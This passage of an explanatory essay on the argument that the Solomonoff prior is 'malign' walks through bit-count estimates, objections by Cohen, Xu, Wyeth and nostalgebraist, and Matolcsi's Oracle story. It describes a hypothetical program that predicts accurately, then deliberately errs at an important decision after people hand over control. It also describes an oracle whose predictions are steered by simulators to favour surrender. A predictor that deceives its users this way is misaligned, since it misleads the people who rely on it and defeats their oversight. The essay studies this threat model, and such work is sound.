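The inhabitants also have to pick our data from the many sequences they might copy. Suppose they choose using chance events in their world. The program then has to include the random bits that lead them to choose our camera. If they chose among all possible data in proportion to their ordinary weights, this would take another 1,500 bits. Adversaria's program would then be 138 bits longer than the ordinary one, and its weight would be negligible.

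Christiano's answer, the "anthropic update", is that the inhabitants would copy only data that someone uses, with the help of a universal distribution, to make an important decision. They gain nothing by copying data from the inside of a star or from a camera that nobody uses. They would also favour predictors whose universal machine makes Adversaria easy to describe, since those give them the most influence.

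Let 2^(−s) be the share of the ordinary weight that belongs to such data. Leaving out everything else raises the share of each remaining sequence by a factor of 2^s, which saves s bits. The ratio between the two programs' weights is therefore

weight of Adversaria's program / weight of the ordinary program = 2^(s − 138).

| Share of the ordinary weight that belongs to important data | Adversaria's program | Ordinary program | Result |
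|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2^40 | 1,598 bits | 1,500 bits | Ordinary program ahead by 2^98 |
| 1 in 2^138 | 1,500 bits | 1,500 bits | Equal weights |
| 1 in 2^900 | 738 bits | 1,500 bits | Adversaria ahead by 2^762 |

The result depends almost entirely on s, which nobody knows. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable universal machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save only 30 to 40 bits, and the inhabitants save more by ignoring places with no observers or no predictors. Xu estimates that the facts about our situation amount to at least a megabyte, or eight million bits, although he acknowledges some "cart-horse issues" with this figure.

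A saving of a megabyte seems too large. Our data are among the important data, so the important data as a whole must have at least as much weight as ours. The saving therefore can't exceed the length of the ordinary description of our data, which is 1,500 bits in this example.

Wyeth reduces the question to a similar comparison. A universal distribution does not assume that its data come from a living being or a robot, so an ordinary program needs bits to pick out such a source. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so they don't need most of those bits. It is unclear whether describing Adversaria takes more bits than this saves.

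Another version of the argument doesn't need a simpler universe. In a reply that Wyeth quotes, Dai supposes that Adversaria has the same laws as Predictoria but different starting conditions, and that its inhabitants build a trillion physical copies of Predictoria. If the starting conditions and the locators are about equally long in both cases, each copy has about as much weight as the original. A trillion is about 2^40, so even if only one such civilisation in a thousand built the copies, they would outweigh the original by a factor of about 2^30. The predictor's forecast in this version depends on how much weight its trillion duplicates get.

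### Before and after the departure

Suppose Adversaria's program has the 762-bit advantage in the last row of the table. Both programs print the same bits until the inhabitants depart from the camera's data, so until then only the prior weights separate them. Like the novel that both Joes read, another ten years of matching footage would leave the odds unchanged, at 2^762 to 1.

These hypotheses eventually make different predictions, unlike hypotheses about the room number of a Joe who never sees it. When Adversaria's inhabitants depart from the ordinary program's output, their program prints, for example, a 1 instead of a 0. If the predictor is in our world, it then sees a 0, which rules out Adversaria's program. The evidence corrects the predictor, but only after it has been almost certain of the wrong answer.

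This is consistent with the convergence theorem, under which a 1,500-bit ordinary program limits the predictor's total error to about 1,500 bits. If Adversaria's program accounts for the data up to the departure, the predictor has accumulated about 738 bits of error by then. The high probability it assigns to the wrong answer adds another 762 bits, bringing the total to about 1,500. That program can't cause further errors, because the data have now ruled it out.

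The theorem limits the sum of the errors but not the harm a single error can do. In a game with a thousand equal bets, one bad prediction hardly matters. But if the predictor recommends a program and people run it, they may have handed over control by the time the prediction turns out to be false, and the predictor's later accuracy would not help them. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes the same point about a version of the method that considers only programs of limited length and running time. A program with goals can predict well on average, stay far below the error limit and choose when to make its mistake.

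There may also be more than one program of this kind. Christiano expects some civilisations to keep copying the data accurately forever. If 1% of Adversaria's weight belongs to programs that do not depart from the data at the first important decision, those programs survive it, and the error is only about seven bits. They still outweigh the ordinary program by an enormous factor, and some of them may depart later.

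One reviewer of Xu's post argued that enough data would remove the danger, because any program that uses its influence must predict something false, and in the long run no computable program can do better than the universal distribution. The argument holds if people can check the predictor on the kinds of questions that matter and recover from its mistakes. But the inhabitants could wait for a decision where no such check is possible. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* adds that they would wait a long time before departing from accurate predictions, so that a long period of passive observation would not expose them.

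Dai suggests that simulators could avoid losing any weight. After interfering with one copy of Predictoria, they could stop it and start another from an untouched version of its history. There would then always be many copies that had matched the real data so far. Wyeth answers that a hypothesis about interference also has to specify when it happens. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions shorter than ten bits, so in a million moments fewer than about one in a thousand can be that simple. So Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not the kind of simulation in which someone interferes. Wyeth admits that this could take many years and that important moments are often easy to specify.

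It is unclear whether the prediction is a mistake. Wyeth originally thought that if a universal distribution gives significant weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too. In Dai's example, if all trillion simulators intervene at the same moment, a trillion predictors correctly forecast the intervention and one is wrong. The forecast is excellent if we judge it by the average success of all these predictors, but terrible if we judge it by what happens in the one unsimulated Predictoria. As with Nora's successors, the verdict depends on how we weight the duplicates.

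### Can a program make the update without any inhabitants?

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, has made several objections to this accounting. One is that Adversaria's inhabitants would not know where to write. In the machine he considers, their whole world exists on work tapes, and they never see the output tape. For every program that prints a 1 in some state, an equally long one prints a 0. The machine has ten internal states and reads one bit from each of three tapes, so it can be in 80 situations. In each one it can print 0, 1 or nothing, which leaves 3^80, or about 10^38, possible output rules. Even if the inhabitants knew their own physics perfectly, they could not work out from it which rule the program uses.

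Christiano replied that the same difficulty applies to our camera. Nobody built it to suit a particular Turing machine, so a program needs many extra instructions to extract its readings from the physics. Most output rules produce rubbish, and the result depends on whether more of the remaining weight belongs to rules that read our camera or to rules that read something an advanced civilisation can control. The civilisation could write its message in the highest-energy events in the universe, in clumps of matter as large as stars, or in a quadrillion cameras. This seems a good reply to Cohen's claim that the inhabitants can do no better than chance, but nobody has measured either share.

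In the other main objection, Cohen accepts that the anthropic update is valuable but argues that a short program could make it directly, by drawing from a universal distribution restricted to data that matter to decision-makers. This program would save the same s bits without simulating a civilisation that might later depart from the data. If it is much shorter than Adversaria's, it should dominate the predictions, which should then be safe.

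Cohen gave rough estimates of the bits each approach needs.

| What the program has to account for | Cohen's estimate |
|---|---|
| Reasoning beings appear | 18 bits |
| The machine has not begun to print before they can act | 18 bits |
| They guess an output channel that they can control | 40 bits |
| They decide to write data that reflect the anthropic update | 15 bits |
| They decide to depart from the data later | 5 bits |
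| Total for the civilisation | 96 bits |
| A program that makes the update directly | 30 bits |

On these figures, the direct program has 2^66 times the weight. Cohen later reduced the 40 bits to 25, which lowers the ratio to 2^51. He gave wide ranges for most of the numbers, including 18 to 100 bits for the direct program.

Christiano thought some of the estimates were too high. The last two steps for the civilisation take 20 bits together, which implies that only one civilisation in a million would attempt the plan. He also doubted that the direct program would be so short, because it would have to define an important decision in terms of physics and search possible worlds for one. A civilisation could build a beacon, a pattern designed to be easy for such a search to find. Christiano expected that for any program that searches for important decisions, there would be a simpler one that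 searches for something a civilisation could make on purpose.

Cohen and Christiano agreed on much of the structure and differed mainly over the lengths of programs that neither had written. Writing the programs would help but would not settle the matter, because there could always be a shorter program of either kind. The choice of machine also matters, since an interpreter of 26 bits would be long enough to reverse a 51-bit advantage. For most pairs of machines, the choice between them could therefore easily decide the disagreement.

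Xu sees a possible defence in this dependence on the machine. People could choose their universal machine using precise details of their own history, which outsiders would need a lot of computation to simulate. No civilisation could then know in advance that this particular predictor would favour it, and each would lose that part of the anthropic update. The defence might fail if some civilisations can simulate the history with little computation, or if many of them coordinate.

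### Simulating someone who uses an uncomputable distribution

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in August 2024. Everything inside a program is computable, so Adversaria's inhabitants cannot compute the universal distribution or simulate anyone who uses the exact distribution. When Xu writes about searching for universes where people use it, he must mean that they use a computable approximation.

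A practical approximation would probably favour fast programs, since nobody can wait while a program simulates billions of years of history before it prints anything. Adversaria's program is short but extremely slow, so the approximation would give it little weight. Its inhabitants could simulate the approximation's users but would have little influence on the approximation itself. They could influence the true universal distribution, but they could not work out what its users would do.

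Adversaria's inhabitants would also end up simulating themselves. If a predictor in Predictoria gives weight to their program, a full simulation of that predictor contains a simulation of Adversaria, which contains another simulation of Predictoria, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time the inhabitants had simulated the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment would already have passed in their own world.

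A commenter replied that influencing a process does not require simulating it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and use that guess without building a copy of the government. Adversaria's inhabitants could likewise reason in general terms about who uses universal distributions and what those users want. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate M increasingly well. The inhabitants might therefore at least estimate the relevant probabilities.

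The blogger answered that a small error in such an estimate can have a large effect. The inhabitants decide what to write by forecasting the predictor, whose own forecast depends on what they write. Nobody has shown that these estimates converge when each side uses a rough model of the other that contains an even rougher model of itself. There is also no general way to tell how close an approximation of M is to the true value. The reply about the experts makes some influence seem possible in principle, but the argument works only if the inhabitants copy a long sequence exactly and then depart from it at the right time.

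The objection is strongest against predictors that someone could build. A speed prior explicitly penalizes slow programs by adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A program that runs for 2^400 steps would have 400 bits added to its length. This penalizes both Adversaria's program and the ordinary program that simulates our universe from the Big Bang, so the program with the most weight might be a quick model of the camera and its surroundings. But *Some problems with making induction benign* points out that a program could reason abstractly about simulators without running a whole universe. Such a program might be both short and fast, so it could survive a speed penalty.

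This leaves a choice like the one Neth described between the ideal distribution and its usable approximations. Christiano's argument is most plausible for a distribution nobody can use, and whether it applies to a given approximation depends on the details. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Malign Prior Arguments*, last revised in February 2026, includes nothing newer than Wyeth's post of April 2025. Wyeth had come to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guessed that the universal distribution is probably safe in practice. He wrote that Adversaria has to be simple, evolve intelligent life early, have a great deal of computing power and be home to beings who care about influencing other universes. If there are several such civilisations, they may also have to coordinate.

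### Probability or importance

David Matolcsi thinks the universal distribution is not essential to the problem. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the consequences of decisions. Humans ask it whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having gone to war with an alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice.

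The Oracle reasons that important predictions are rare in the real world but take little compute to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation whose makers want to influence oracles like itself. It estimates what most simulators value and infers that they probably favour the aliens. Such simulators would show the president approving of surrender and disapproving of war. The Oracle therefore predicts that surrender will lead to approval, and the humans surrender.

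In this story, the Oracle counts simulations, whereas a universal distribution would add up their weights. Matolcsi turns to the universal distribution only because counting fails in an infinite universe, which requires some other measure over observer-moments. In a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy also argues that the problem is more general. She expects it to affect any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses and states them as predictions of its own observations. Such a reasoner needs to explain why it has its particular viewpoint, and a simulation designed around that viewpoint is a simple explanation.

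Matolcsi thinks the humans were wrong to ask for a probability. If they live in the real world, a large part of the universe may depend on their choice. If they are in a simulation that takes little compute, very little does. So they should multiply the probability of each case by how much their choice would affect in that case. Suppose the Oracle is a million times more likely to be in a simulation, but a choice in the real world affects a billion times as much. The real world then counts a thousand times more in the decision, even though the Oracle's prediction is almost certainly about a simulation.

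This resembles the account on which the weights express care, and it means one doesn't need to know which duplicate one is. But the humans still have to decide how much is at stake in each place. According to *Some problems with making induction benign*, a rule for measuring importance would have to be right before the predictor had learned anything about the universe. Suppose the rule treats control over a large region of space as important. A distant civilisation could then build real planets that look like Earth and give their inhabitants control over a large but worthless region. The rule would count those planets as important, and the civilisation could again decide what data the predictor receives next.
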